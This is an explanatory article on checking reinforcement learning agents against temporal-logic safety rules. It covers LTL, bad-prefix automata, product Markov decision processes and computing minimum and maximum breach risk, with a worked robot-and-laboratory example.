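# Checking reinforcement learning agents against temporal-logic safety rules: the product Markov decision process and its safe states

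## Agents, labels and safety rules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward alone does not keep an agent from doing harm, so engineers add safety rules. Many useful rules concern the order of events rather than a single forbidden situation. For example, a robot may enter an office, but not between handling a sample and washing. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, gives such rules an exact meaning. Researchers in formal verification, the field that proves properties of hardware and software from mathematical models, turn such a rule into a small automaton, join it to a model of the agent's world, and use the joint model to compute how likely the agent is to break the rule. Engineers can then use these probabilities to limit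 what the agent does, for instance with a shield, which replaces dangerous actions.

### The model of the world

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states with an initial state s₀, a set of actions, and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A labelled MDP also has a set of atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are either true or false in each state, and a labelling function L that gives the set of propositions true in each state. A reward function R assigns a number to each state.

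For example, suppose a robot moves around a building with a corridor, a laboratory, a washroom and an office. The corridor leads to the other three rooms, and each of those leads only back to the corridor. From the corridor, the robot chooses which room to head for. If it chooses the office, it always gets there. If it chooses the laboratory or the washroom, it gets there with probability 0.95 and ends up in the office instead with probability 0.05. The laboratory has the label {sample}, the washroom {wash}, the office {office}, and the corridor the empty label ∅. The robot starts in the corridor and earns a reward of 1 on each visit to the laboratory.

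A path is an alternating sequence of states and actions, such as corridor, head for the laboratory, laboratory, go back, corridor. Its trace is the sequence of its states' labels, here ∅, {sample}, ∅. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function from the whole path so far to a probability distribution over actions, so a policy may randomise and depend on the past. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. Under a policy π, every event in the model has a definite probability, written Pr_π.

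Reinforcement learning adds an objective and an obstacle. The objective is the expected discounted reward,

J(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ],

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early reward count for more than late reward. The obstacle is that the agent usually does not know P and has only its own experience to learn from. Computing the probability of a breach, on the other hand, takes either the transition probabilities or good estimates of them. Many methods ask for only part of them: Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows the dynamics that bear on safety, and leave the rest to learning. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) the split goes further, with a separate labelled MDP, learned from data, that holds safety-related information and no rewards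 at all.

### Rules in linear temporal logic

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is a statement about infinite traces, built from the atomic propositions, the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and a few operators for time.

| Operator | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ holds at the next step | alarm → X stop: if the alarm sounds now, the robot stands still one step later |
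| F φ | φ holds now or at some later step | F wash: the robot washes sooner or later |
| G φ | φ holds now and at every later step | G ¬collision: the robot never collides |
| φ U ψ | φ holds until ψ does, and ψ does come | ¬move U charged: the robot stays put until its battery is full, and the battery does fill |
| φ W ψ | φ holds until ψ does, or for ever if ψ never comes | ¬office W wash: the robot stays out of the office unless and until it washes |

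Only X and U are basic. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define F φ as "true U φ" and G φ as ¬F¬φ, and the "weak until" W is then short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. The rule for the robot reads

G(sample → (¬office W wash)).

Whenever the robot is handling a sample, it must stay out of the office from that step on until it washes. Because the rule uses W, a robot that moves between the laboratory and the corridor forever, without washing or entering the office, obeys it. With U in place of W, the same robot would break the rule, because U also requires that it eventually wash.

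### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

A safety property is a rule whose every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define this precisely using bad prefixes. A bad prefix is a finite sequence of labels that no infinite continuation can turn into a trace that obeys the rule. A rule is a safety property if every trace that violates it begins with a bad prefix. For G ¬collision, the bad prefixes are the finite sequences that contain a collision.

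A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite sequence can rule it out. F wash is a typical example, because however long the robot has gone without washing, it may still wash later. Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property, since "the robot washes within ten steps" is violated once ten steps pass without washing.

The sample rule is a safety property. A trace violates it exactly when the robot is in the office at some step, handled a sample at that step or before, and did not wash in between. The sequence up to that step is a bad prefix.

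It can be hard to tell whether a less transparent formula expresses a safety property. Kupferman and Vardi cite a proof by Sistla that deciding this for LTL formulas is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the formula's length. Bad prefixes can also be hard to recognize, as in their example G(p ∨ (Xq ∧ X¬q)). Since q cannot be both true and false at the next step, the formula is equivalent to G p. A single state without p is therefore already a bad prefix, but readers have to notice the contradiction to see this.

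### From a rule to an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with finitely many internal states. It reads one label at a time, and its current state and the label determine its next state. The property automaton of a safety rule accepts exactly the bad prefixes, so it enters an accepting state as soon as the rule is permanently broken.

For the sample rule three states suffice.

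- *Clean* is the starting state. The automaton stays there until it reads a label with sample in it, and then moves to *carrying*.
- From *carrying* it returns to *clean* on reading wash, moves to *violated* on reading office, and otherwise stays where it is.
- *Violated* is the accepting state, and the automaton never leaves it.

(In the building no room has two facts in its label. If one did, washing would take precedence: a label with both wash and sample leads to *clean*, and a label with sample and office but no wash leads straight to *violated*.)

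If the robot goes from the corridor to the laboratory, back to the corridor, to the washroom, back to the corridor and then to the office, the trace is ∅, {sample}, ∅, {wash}, ∅, {office}, and the automaton passes through *clean*, *carrying*, *carrying*, *clean*, *clean*, *clean*. If it visits the office before the washroom instead, the trace is ∅, {sample}, ∅, {office}, ∅, {wash}, and the states are *clean*, *carrying*, *carrying*, *violated*, *violated*, *violated*. The first four labels of this second trace form a bad prefix, because washing afterwards cannot undo the violation. The first three do not, because the robot could still wash before entering the office.

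Kupferman and Vardi's construction gives such an automaton for every LTL safety formula. A standard translation first turns the formula into an automaton that accepts the infinite traces that obey the rule. This automaton is nondeterministic, so after a given finite sequence it may be in any of several states. The construction tracks the set of all these possible states. If no infinite continuation leads to acceptance from any state in the set, the sequence is a bad prefix. The next set depends only on the current set and the next label, and a finite set of states has only finitely many subsets. The tracked sets therefore serve as the states of a deterministic finite automaton, whose accepting states are the sets from which no infinite continuation can be accepted.

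The first translation can produce a number of states exponential in the length of the formula, and the lists add a second exponential. Kupferman and Vardi prove that for some formulas no construction avoids this doubly exponential growth. They also observe that it is usually enough to detect at least one bad prefix of every violating trace, perhaps a few steps late, and that for natural formulas a much smaller nondeterministic automaton can do this. Rules that people write by hand tend to be short, and the sample rule needs three states.

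Some rules, such as "the lamp is on at every even-numbered step", cannot be written in LTL, even though a finite automaton can recognise their bad prefixes. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, therefore state their results for regular safety properties, which are the safety properties whose bad prefixes a finite automaton can recognise.

### Why the current room is not enough

Entering the office from the corridor is harmless if the robot has washed since its last sample and a breach if it has not. The corridor and its label are the same in both cases, so a memoryless policy over rooms must head for the office with the same probability z in both. For the robot ever to go there on purpose, z must be above 0. On its first move from the corridor after a sample, the robot then enters the office with probability z + 0.05(1 − z), where 0.05 is the chance of drifting there when it heads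 elsewhere. For z = 0.4 this is 0.43. A policy that also tracks whether the robot has washed can set z to 0 until it has, which leaves only the unavoidable 0.05 chance of drift, and can head for the office freely afterwards.

Goodall and Belardinelli note that for rules more complex than "never enter these states", memoryless policies may miss the required level of safety or earn less reward than policies with memory. The automaton supplies this memory. Its three states record all the agent needs to remember about the past to know what the rule now forbids.

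### The threshold

With drift in the building, no policy can visit the laboratory and be certain of obeying the rule. The designer therefore sets a threshold ν, the highest probability of a breach that is acceptable over a whole run. For a rule φ the task becomes

maximise J(π) subject to Pr_π(the trace violates φ) ≤ ν.

The symbol ν comes from Heck and colleagues. Other papers write the same condition as a probability of at least 1 − ε or 1 − p that the trace obeys the rule. Setting ν = 0 recovers the older requirement that nothing bad ever happen, which in the building would keep the robot out of the laboratory permanently.

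The threshold limits the probability of a breach over the whole run, not at each step. Each visit to the laboratory requires at least one more walk on which the robot may drift into the office unwashed. The probability of a breach is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 for two visits and about 0.143 for three, so at ν = 0.1 the robot can plan on two visits but not three.

The robot therefore needs more memory than the automaton provides. Suppose its policy depends only on the room and whether the robot is clean. Then either the robot never heads for the laboratory when clean, or it does so with some positive probability on every return to the corridor. In the second case the visits never stop, and the robot eventually breaks the rule with probability 1. To make use of ν = 0.1, it has to count its visits. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall give a similar reason for allowing policies that depend on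 the past. Reward is discounted but the probability of a breach is not, so an optimal memoryless policy may not exist.

### Probability and expected cost

Most work on safe reinforcement learning instead uses a constrained MDP, in which each step carries a cost and the designer caps the expected total cost of a run. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this formulation is popular because expected cost is a sum over steps, just like expected reward, so familiar methods apply to both. A bound on probability is less convenient. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it lacked a ready formula for its gradient, which many learning algorithms use to improve a policy, until their own earlier work supplied one.

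The two limits can give very different results. Suppose that each unwashed entry into the office costs 1. One robot makes exactly one such entry in every run. Another makes a hundred in one run out of a hundred and none in the others. Both have an expected cost of 1, so a cap of 1 admits both. The probability of a breach is 1 for the first robot and 0.01 for the second, so a threshold of ν = 0.05 admits only the second. Chen and colleagues make the same objection to cost budgets in driving, where a budget can allow a violation in every run. The probability bound, however, ignores how many more unwashed entries the second robot makes after its first.

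Single runs can do far more or less damage than the average, even when the average meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which an agent earns one unit of reward and suffers one unit of damage each time it goes left, and stops when it goes right. Under a cap c on expected damage, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. For c = 5 this probability is 5/6, so one run in six ends without damage and about one in three exceeds five units. A policy that goes left exactly five times earns the same expected reward and never exceeds the limit.

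One limit does imply the other in one direction. A run with a breach contains at least one breach, so

Pr(at least one breach) ≤ E[number of breaches],

and a cap of ν on the expected number guarantees a probability of at most ν. The converse fails: the robot with a hundred entries in one run out of a hundred passes the test Pr ≤ 0.05 and misses the corresponding cap twentyfold. Replacing the probability bound by the cap is therefore safe but may cost reward. Chen and colleagues bound the loss, for runs of T + 1 steps and a sufficiently rich class of policies, by λνT/(T + 1), where λ measures how much reward a slight loosening of the cap would bring. The loss is small where the cap is easy to meet. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same line for walking and flying robots: a well-chosen cost can imply a bound on the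 probability of collision, but the two formulations are not equivalent.

Discounting widens the gap between the expected cost and the probability of a breach. With γ = 0.99, a breach at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the discounted cost, though the harm is the same as at step 1. The gap closes if the designer assigns a cost of 1 to the first breach and 0 to later ones, and does not discount. The total cost is then 1 in runs that break the rule and 0 in all others, so its expected value is the probability of a breach. But this cost cannot be a function of the current room alone, because the robot can be in the same room whether or not it has already broken the rule.

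## Combining the world model with the rule

The MDP records which room the robot is in, and the property automaton records whether the robot has washed since its last sample. The product MDP joins the two, so each of its states is a pair (s, q) of a world state s and an automaton state q. The corridor becomes three product states, (corridor, *clean*), (corridor, *carrying*) and (corridor, *violated*), and a policy can act differently in each.

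### The definition

Write δ(q, ℓ) for the state to which the automaton moves from q on reading the label ℓ, q₀ for its starting state, and F for its set of accepting states. The product has

- as states, all pairs (s, q);
- as initial state, (s₀, δ(q₀, L(s₀)));
- the same actions as the MDP, and the same reward R(s) in every pair that contains s;
- the transition probabilities

P⊗((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

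A product state (s, q) is violating if q belongs to F. At each step, the world moves with the same probabilities as in the original MDP, and the automaton then reads the label of the new world state s′. Given q, each s′ determines exactly one next automaton state q′, so the transition probabilities from (s, q) under an action still add up to 1, and the product is itself an MDP.

### A robot with two trips to make

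A small example shows the construction. The robot must handle a sample in each of two laboratories, wash after each, and finish in the office. It starts in lab1 and moves to corridor1, where it can take the action "short" or "long". "Short" leads to wash1 with probability 0.9 and to the office with probability 0.1, while "long" leads to them with probabilities 0.98 and 0.02. From wash1 the robot goes to lab2 and then to corridor2, where the same two actions lead to wash2 or to the office. From wash2 it goes to the office, and it never leaves the office. Each room has the same label as its counterpart in the earlier building.

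Seven rooms and three automaton states give 21 pairs. The robot starts in (lab1, δ(*clean*, {sample})) = (lab1, *carrying*) and can reach only eight of these pairs.

| Product state | Action | Next product state |
|---|---|---|
| (lab1, *carrying*) | go on | (corridor1, *carrying*) |
| (corridor1, *carrying*) | short | (wash1, *clean*) 0.9, (office, *violated*) 0.1 |
| | long | (wash1, *clean*) 0.98, (office, *violated*) 0.02 |
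| (wash1, *clean*) | go on | (lab2, *carrying*) |
| (lab2, *carrying*) | go on | (corridor2, *carrying*) |
| (corridor2, *carrying*) | short | (wash2, *clean*) 0.9, (office, *violated*) 0.1 |
| | long | (wash2, *clean*) 0.98, (office, *violated*) 0.02 |
| (wash2, *clean*) | go on | (office, *clean*) |
| (office, *clean*) | stay | (office, *clean*) |
| (office, *violated*) | stay | (office, *violated*) |

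The other 13 pairs, such as (lab1, *clean*), cannot occur, because a robot in a laboratory has just handled a sample. The office is one state in the MDP, whether the robot arrives washed or unwashed, but it appears twice in the product, which separates the good ending from the bad one.

### Which label the automaton reads

With this definition, q always reflects the room the robot is in now. Katoen's *Verifying Linear-Time Properties* (2011) uses the same convention for Markov chains, which are MDPs without a choice of action. In *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* by Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2021), the product instead starts in (s₀, q₀). When the agent moves from s to s′, the automaton reads L(s), the label of the state the agent leaves, so q covers the past only up to the previous state.

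Either convention works if used consistently. Under the second, a breach appears one step late. If the robot drifts into the office on its first trip, it is first in (office, *carrying*) and one step later in (office, *violated*). The delay changes no probability over an infinite run, but a simulation that stops as soon as the robot enters the office would miss the breach.

Mixing the two conventions can make the automaton miss the first label. If the product starts in (s₀, q₀), as in the second convention, but the automaton reads the label of the state entered, as in the first, it never reads the initial label L(s₀). For example, the robot starts in (lab1, *clean*) and moves to (corridor1, *clean*), and the automaton does not record the first sample. If the robot drifts into the office on this trip, it ends in (office, *clean*), which counts as safe.

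If a robot takes the short way on the first trip and the long way on the second, the true probability of a breach is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118, but the faulty product gives 0.018. This error also reverses the choice of route in corridor1. In the faulty product, a drift on the first trip adds nothing to the probability of a breach and prevents the second trip, so the short way appears slightly safer than the long way (0.018 against 0.0196), although it is five times as likely to end in an immediate breach.

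The opposite mixture starts in (s₀, δ(q₀, L(s₀))) and reads the label of the state the robot is leaving, so the automaton reads the first label twice. This does not affect the sample rule, because a second sample changes nothing. But a rule that allows only one sample would count as broken as soon as the robot left lab1.

Published papers contain such slips. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, define a product that starts in (s₀, q₀) and reads the label of the state entered. Taken literally, this definition skips the first label, even though their example formula requires a certain fact to hold at the first step. Goodall and Belardinelli also pair the initial world states with q₀ in their definition, but their theorem correctly starts from δ(q₀, L(s)).

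### Why the two probabilities agree

The construction is useful because of one equation. For every policy π of the MDP,

Pr_π(the trace violates φ) = Pr_π⊗(the run reaches a violating product state),

where π⊗ is the same policy carried over to the product. Katoen gives the result for Markov chains, and Goodall and Belardinelli write out the proof for an MDP under a fixed policy. It goes as follows.

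1. *Each path has one lift.* Take a path with world states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and let the automaton read the labels as they come: m₀ = δ(q₀, L(s₀)), and m_{t+1} = δ(m_t, L(s_{t+1})). Since the automaton is deterministic, there is exactly one such sequence. Pairing the two sequences gives the lifted path (s₀, m₀), (s₁, m₁), … with the same actions. Conversely, any path of the product that begins in its initial state must have m₀, m₁, … as its second entries, because every other move has probability 0. Dropping the second entries gives back the original path.

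2. *Each policy has one lift.* The history of pairs holds no more information than the history of world states, because the second entries follow from the labels. So π⊗ simply takes the same actions after a lifted history as π takes after the original. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) states this one-to-one match between the strategies of a model and those of its product with a bad-prefix automaton.

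3. *Lifting preserves probability.* The probability of a finite path is the product, over its steps, of the probability that the policy takes the action and the probability P(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) that the world responds with the next state. The lifted path has the same factors. As Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, explain, the probabilities of finite paths determine the probability of every event about infinite ones. So any set of paths has the same probability as the set of their lifts.

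4. *Breaches match.* A path breaks the rule exactly when one of its finite beginnings has a bad prefix as its trace. The automaton accepts exactly the bad prefixes, so this happens exactly when some m_t lies in F, which means that the lifted path enters a violating state.

Steps 3 and 4 together give the equation. In the two-trip world, the earlier robot that goes short and then long reaches the office unwashed on the second trip with probability 1 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.018. Multiplying along the rooms or along the pairs gives the same result.

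Katoen's lecture also shows how the product simplifies the calculation. Without it, the probability of a breach is a sum over all the shortest paths whose traces are bad prefixes, and there are infinitely many of these in a building where the robot can circle between corridor and laboratory. In the product, the probability of a breach is the probability of reaching a fixed set of states, and for a finite Markov chain, solving a system of linear equations gives this probability.

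### What fails without determinism

Step 1 needs a deterministic automaton. A nondeterministic one may have several next states for the same label, so a path no longer has a single lift. In the usual construction, the policy chooses among these states, and its actions become pairs of a world action and a next automaton state. But a nondeterministic automaton accepts a trace if some sequence of choices succeeds, even if finding that sequence requires knowing the whole trace. The policy has to choose without knowing what comes next, so it may choose wrongly on a trace that the automaton accepts.

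*On the Succinctness of Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe and Tang, 2023) gives an example in which using a nondeterministic automaton in the product halves the computed probability. A source emits a 0. Each later letter is 0 or 1 with probability 1/4 each, or an end marker with probability 1/2, and the marker repeats forever once it appears. The rule requires that the last digit before the marker be a 1, or that the marker never appear. The source satisfies the rule with probability 1/4. The paper's nondeterministic automaton for the rule must guess, at some 1, that this is the last digit. In the product, the policy must make that guess before the next letter is drawn, and it succeeds only if that letter is a 1 and the one after it is the marker. The best value in the product is therefore 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

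There the product understates the probability of obeying the rule, so it errs on the side of caution. With an automaton that accepts bad prefixes, the product can instead understate the risk of breaking the rule. Suppose the automaton for the sample rule can either move to *carrying* or stay in *clean* when it reads sample in *clean*. It still accepts exactly the bad prefixes, because for each of them some sequence of choices leads to *violated*. But a policy that makes these choices to minimise risk will always stay in *clean*, so the product gives a risk of 0 even though the robot may well walk into the office unwashed.

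Kupferman and Vardi's construction avoids the problem by producing a deterministic automaton, though a larger one. Schewe and Tang study an intermediate class, the good-for-MDPs automata. In any finite MDP, a policy can resolve such an automaton's nondeterministic choices without lowering the maximum probability of satisfying the rule. They prove that these automata do not always save space, since some safety rules have a nondeterministic automaton with about n states but no good-for-MDPs automaton with fewer than 2ⁿ.

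### Why the product needs no further memory for minimum risk

Let V_min(x) be the lowest probability of reaching a violating state from product state x that any policy can achieve, including policies that depend on the full history. A single policy that depends only on the current product state can achieve this minimum from every product state.

To see why, suppose an action leads from a non-violating state x to a next state x′. The earlier history does not affect what can happen afterwards, so the best continuation has risk V_min(x′). Therefore, V_min(x) is the smallest average of V_min(x′) that any action offers. We then fix one such action for each state and always take it.

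Under this policy, the expected value of V_min at the state the run reaches after n steps equals V_min(x) for every n. V_min is 1 in violating states, which the run never leaves, and is never negative, so this expected value is at least the probability that the robot has broken the rule within n steps. Taking the limit as n grows, the probability that the robot ever breaks the rule is at most V_min(x), and by definition no policy can make it lower than V_min(x).

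Bozkurt and colleagues use this fact and describe how such a policy works in the original MDP. It is a finite-memory policy, with a finite set of modes, a rule for updating the mode after each step, and a rule for choosing an action from the mode and the state. The modes are the automaton states. The argument covers only minimum risk. A robot that collects reward under a threshold may still have to count its visits to the laboratory.

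### Tracking the rule at run time

The agent never has to build the product. It keeps one extra variable, q, and proceeds as follows.

1. At the start, set q to δ(q₀, L(s₀)).
2. Choose an action on the basis of (s, q).
3. Observe the new state s′ and its label, replace q by δ(q, L(s′)), and return to step 2.

These steps use only the automaton and the labels. Bozkurt and colleagues note that one can therefore construct the product "conceptually" even when the transition probabilities and the graph of possible transitions are unknown. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, likewise recommend updating q from the observed labels instead of building the product explicitly. The unreachable pairs then add no work, because a robot in the two-trip world will reach only the eight pairs in the table.

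Because the product is an MDP, a learning algorithm can use (s, q) wherever it would have used s. No function of the room could express the cost of 1 for the first breach, but in the product that cost is assigned to the step that takes q into *violated*.

Knowing δ also lets the agent learn more from each step. The world's transitions from s do not depend on q, so one observed move from corridor1 to wash1 gives the agent a transition for each of the three automaton states. *Clean* and *carrying* lead to *clean*, and *violated* leads to *violated*. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that this technique, called counterfactual experience, carries over from work on reward machines, which are automata that determine rewards.

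The method relies on the agent reading the labels correctly. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to reach a green region but has only blue sensors. For safety, missing a label is worse than failing to reach a goal. If the robot fails to notice the sample in lab1, q stays at *clean* and the robot treats the office as harmless until it detects another sample.

### Deadlines

A rule with a deadline, such as "the robot washes within k steps of handling a sample", needs an automaton that counts. The state *carrying* splits into k copies, *carrying-k* down to *carrying-1*, numbered by the steps left. The automaton moves from *clean* to *carrying-k* on reading sample, and returns from *carrying-j* to *clean* on reading wash. On any other label it moves from *carrying-j* to *carrying-(j−1)*, or to *violated* if j = 1. A second sample does not restart the count, because one wash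 by the earlier deadline meets both. With *clean* and *violated*, the automaton has k + 2 states. To enforce the office rule as well, the designer makes every copy of *carrying* move to *violated* on reading office.

For k = 2, the two-trip robot is in (lab1, *carrying-2*), then in (corridor1, *carrying-1*), and reaches wash1 just in time. If the long way went through one more passage, the automaton would read a third label without wash there and move to *violated*. The route that is safer under the office rule alone would then always miss the deadline.

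Goodall and Belardinelli use such a rule in the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine that has picked up a diver must surface within 30 steps. They report an automaton of 31 states, one fewer than the count above, presumably because they count the pick-up as the first step or leave out the violated state.

Designers can also keep each rule in its own automaton. Bozkurt and colleagues do this with a safety rule and a task, so each of their product states combines a world state with one state from each automaton. With two safety rules, the agent updates both automata from the same label, and a product state is violating if either automaton has accepted.

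## Computing risk and safe sets

Besides the minimum risk V_min(x), a designer needs the maximum risk V_max(x), which is the highest probability of reaching a violating state from x under any policy. If V_min at the initial state exceeds the threshold ν, no policy meets the limit, and the designer has to relax the rule or change the environment. If V_max at the initial state is at most ν, every policy meets the limit, and the agent needs no restriction.

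### The risk equations

Both functions satisfy an equation that looks one step ahead. At a violating state, V_min(x) = 1. At every other state,

V_min(x) = min over actions a of Σ P⊗(x, a, x′) · V_min(x′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states x′. The equation for V_max has max in place of min. The sum itself is Q_min(x, a), the lowest risk that remains possible once the agent has taken action a in x, so V_min(x) is the smallest of the values Q_min(x, a). Under a fixed policy π there is nothing to minimise, and the risk V_π(x) is the average over the actions that π takes.

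The two-trip world has no loops apart from the two office states, where the robot stays for ever, so the values follow by working backwards from the end. From (wash2, *clean*) the robot enters the office washed, and its risk is 0. In (corridor2, *carrying*) the short way has a risk of 0.1 and the long way 0.02. The robot has only one action in lab2 and wash1, so these states have the same risk as corridor2. In corridor1 a second trip is still to come:

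Q_min(short) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118,
Q_min(long) = 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396.

The maximum risk there is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, for a robot that goes short both times.

| Product state | V_min | V_max | Q_min of "short" | Q_min of "long" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (lab1, *carrying*) | 0.0396 | 0.19 | – | – |
| (corridor1, *carrying*) | 0.0396 | 0.19 | 0.118 | 0.0396 |
| (wash1, *clean*) | 0.02 | 0.1 | – | – |
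| (lab2, *carrying*) | 0.02 | 0.1 | – | – |
| (corridor2, *carrying*) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| (wash2, *clean*) | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| (office, *clean*) | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| (office, *violated*) | 1 | 1 | – | – |

The value 0.118 for "short" in corridor1 is calculated for a robot that takes the long way on the second trip. This is because Q_min is always calculated for an agent that behaves as safely as it can after the first action, whatever that action is.

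### Why the least solution is the right one

In models with loops, the equations can have many solutions. For example, if the only action in a state is "wait", which leaves the robot where it is, the state's equation is x = x. Every number solves this equation, but the state's risk is 0 because a robot that waits forever never breaks the rule. The two-trip world contains such a state, (office, *clean*). Setting its value to 1 instead of 0 makes the value 1 at wash2, then at corridor2, and so on back to the start. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that the function with the value 1 everywhere solves the equations of every model.

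The true risk is the least solution of the equation. Let B be the risk update, which takes a function on the product states and returns the right-hand side of the equation (with 1 at violating states). Let V₀ be 1 at violating states and 0 elsewhere, and let Vₙ₊₁ = B(Vₙ). Then Vₙ(x) is the lowest possible probability of a violation within n steps from x. These values never fall as n grows, so they approach a limit that solves the equation.

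Let y be any solution with values between 0 and 1. V₀ is at most y everywhere, and B preserves order because larger inputs never give smaller averages. Hence V₁ = B(V₀) ≤ B(y) = y, and repeating this step gives Vₙ ≤ y for every n. The limit is therefore also at most y, so it is the least solution.

It remains to show that the limit equals V_min. Every policy's risk over a whole run is at least the minimum risk over the first n steps, so the limit is at most V_min. Conversely, a memoryless policy can choose in each state an action that minimizes the expected value of the limit function at the next state. By the earlier argument for memoryless policies, this policy's risk is at most the limit, so V_min is also at most the limit.

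### What the graph settles

Whether the robot can avoid a breach for certain depends only on which moves are possible, not on their probabilities, so a graph search can find the states with zero minimum risk before any numerical work. The search starts with all non-violating states and removes each state in which every action has some chance of leading out of the set, repeating this until nothing changes. In each remaining state, some action keeps the robot inside the set for certain, so the minimum risk is 0. From a removed state, every policy has some chance of reaching a violating state, so its minimum risk is above 0. This is because every action there may lead to a violating state or to a state removed earlier, from which the same argument applies.

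In the two-trip world, the search removes the two corridors in the first round, the two laboratories in the second and wash1 in the third, leaving only (wash2, *clean*) and (office, *clean*). Chatterjee and colleagues express the same search as a distance, which is 0 at a violating state. At any other state, each action has a value of 1 plus the smallest distance among its possible successors, and the state's distance is the largest of these values. The distance equals the round in which the search removes the state, and it is infinite exactly where the minimum risk is 0.

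A second search finds the states where a breach is certain whatever the robot does. It first marks the zero-risk states, then works backwards, marking every non-violating state in which some action may lead to a marked state. Every unmarked state has a minimum risk of 1, because the robot has no chance of reaching a zero-risk state before a violating one. One example is the pair (office, *carrying*), which occurs when the automaton reads each label one step late, so the breach has happened but the automaton has not yet accepted.

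Once the zero-risk states have the value 0, the equation for V_min has only one solution, as Chatterjee and colleagues explain, but the equation for V_max can still have many. Suppose a state x has two actions: "wait", which stays in x, and "go", which leads to a violating or a harmless state with probability ½ each. The equation is then V_max(x) = max(V_max(x), ½), and every number from ½ to 1 solves it. The true value is ½, since waiting never causes a violation.

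Such a state is the simplest case of an end component, a set of states where some policy can keep the run forever while moving between all of them. Model checkers, the programs that compute these probabilities, handle the problem by merging each end component that is not part of a larger one into a single state. Merging is unnecessary for minimum risk because an end component without violating states has zero minimum risk, so the first search has already found it.

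### Solving the equations

Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear inequalities. For minimum risk, the program has one unknown v(x) for each product state:

maximise Σ v(x)
subject to v(x) ≤ Σ P⊗(x, a, x′) · v(x′) for every non-violating state x and every action a,
with v(x) = 1 at violating states and v(x) = 0 at zero-risk states.

The inequalities keep v(x) at or below the average for each action, and the maximisation raises it to the smallest of these averages. The zero-risk condition is essential because the inequality for the "wait" state is just v ≤ v, so without the condition the program would raise v to 1 there.

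Linear programming is the only approach to these equations known to take time polynomial in the size of the model, but it is slow in practice. In *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) ran ten linear-programming solvers on 80 benchmark problems, with a 15-minute limit on each. Gurobi, a commercial solver, solved the most correctly, 47, and several solved fewer than 12. Value iteration, whose running time can grow exponentially in the worst case, solved 74 correctly in one tool and 72 in another.

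Value iteration computes the sequence V₀, V₁, V₂, … from the proof above and stops when the values seem to have settled. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), tools use this method most because it is fast and handles large models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives |A||S|² operations for one sweep through all states, or fewer if each action leads to few states. For a product with N world states, m automaton states and k actions, a sweep takes at most k·m·N² multiplications rather than k·m²·N², because each next world state determines the next automaton state.

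The update order of the states also affects how long the computation takes. In the two-trip world, updating states backwards from the office gives every value in a single pass. Tools generalise this by splitting the model into groups of states that can all reach one another and solving the groups from the end of the run towards its start. Even within a group, Hartmanns and colleagues found that value iteration was two to eight times slower when it updated states in random order than when it updated the last states first.

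When the number of steps is limited, the calculation is exact. After h sweeps, V_h(x) is the minimum probability of a breach within h steps, so h sweeps solve the finite-horizon problem without a stopping rule. The best action may then depend on the number of steps left as well as on the product state. In corridor1, the minimum risk is 0.02 with up to three steps left and 0.0396 with four or more, because the robot needs four steps to reach the office on the second trip.

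Policy iteration, the third standard method, computes the risk of one policy, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until no switch helps. There are only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so it ends with an exact answer if it solves the equations for each policy exactly. Hartmanns and colleagues prove that with a solver accurate only to within ε, the final result can be off by more than ε, because the error can keep the algorithm from detecting an improvement.

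### Stopping too early

Value iteration approaches the risk from below, and its values can still be far from the true risk when a sweep barely changes them. Consider a state with a single action, which keeps the robot in that state with probability 0.999 and moves it to a violating state or a harmless one with probability 0.0005 each. The robot eventually leaves, and the two exits are equally likely, so the risk is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and obtains 0.0005 after one sweep. A program that stops when no value changes by more than 0.001 would stop after this sweep, with a result a thousand times too small.

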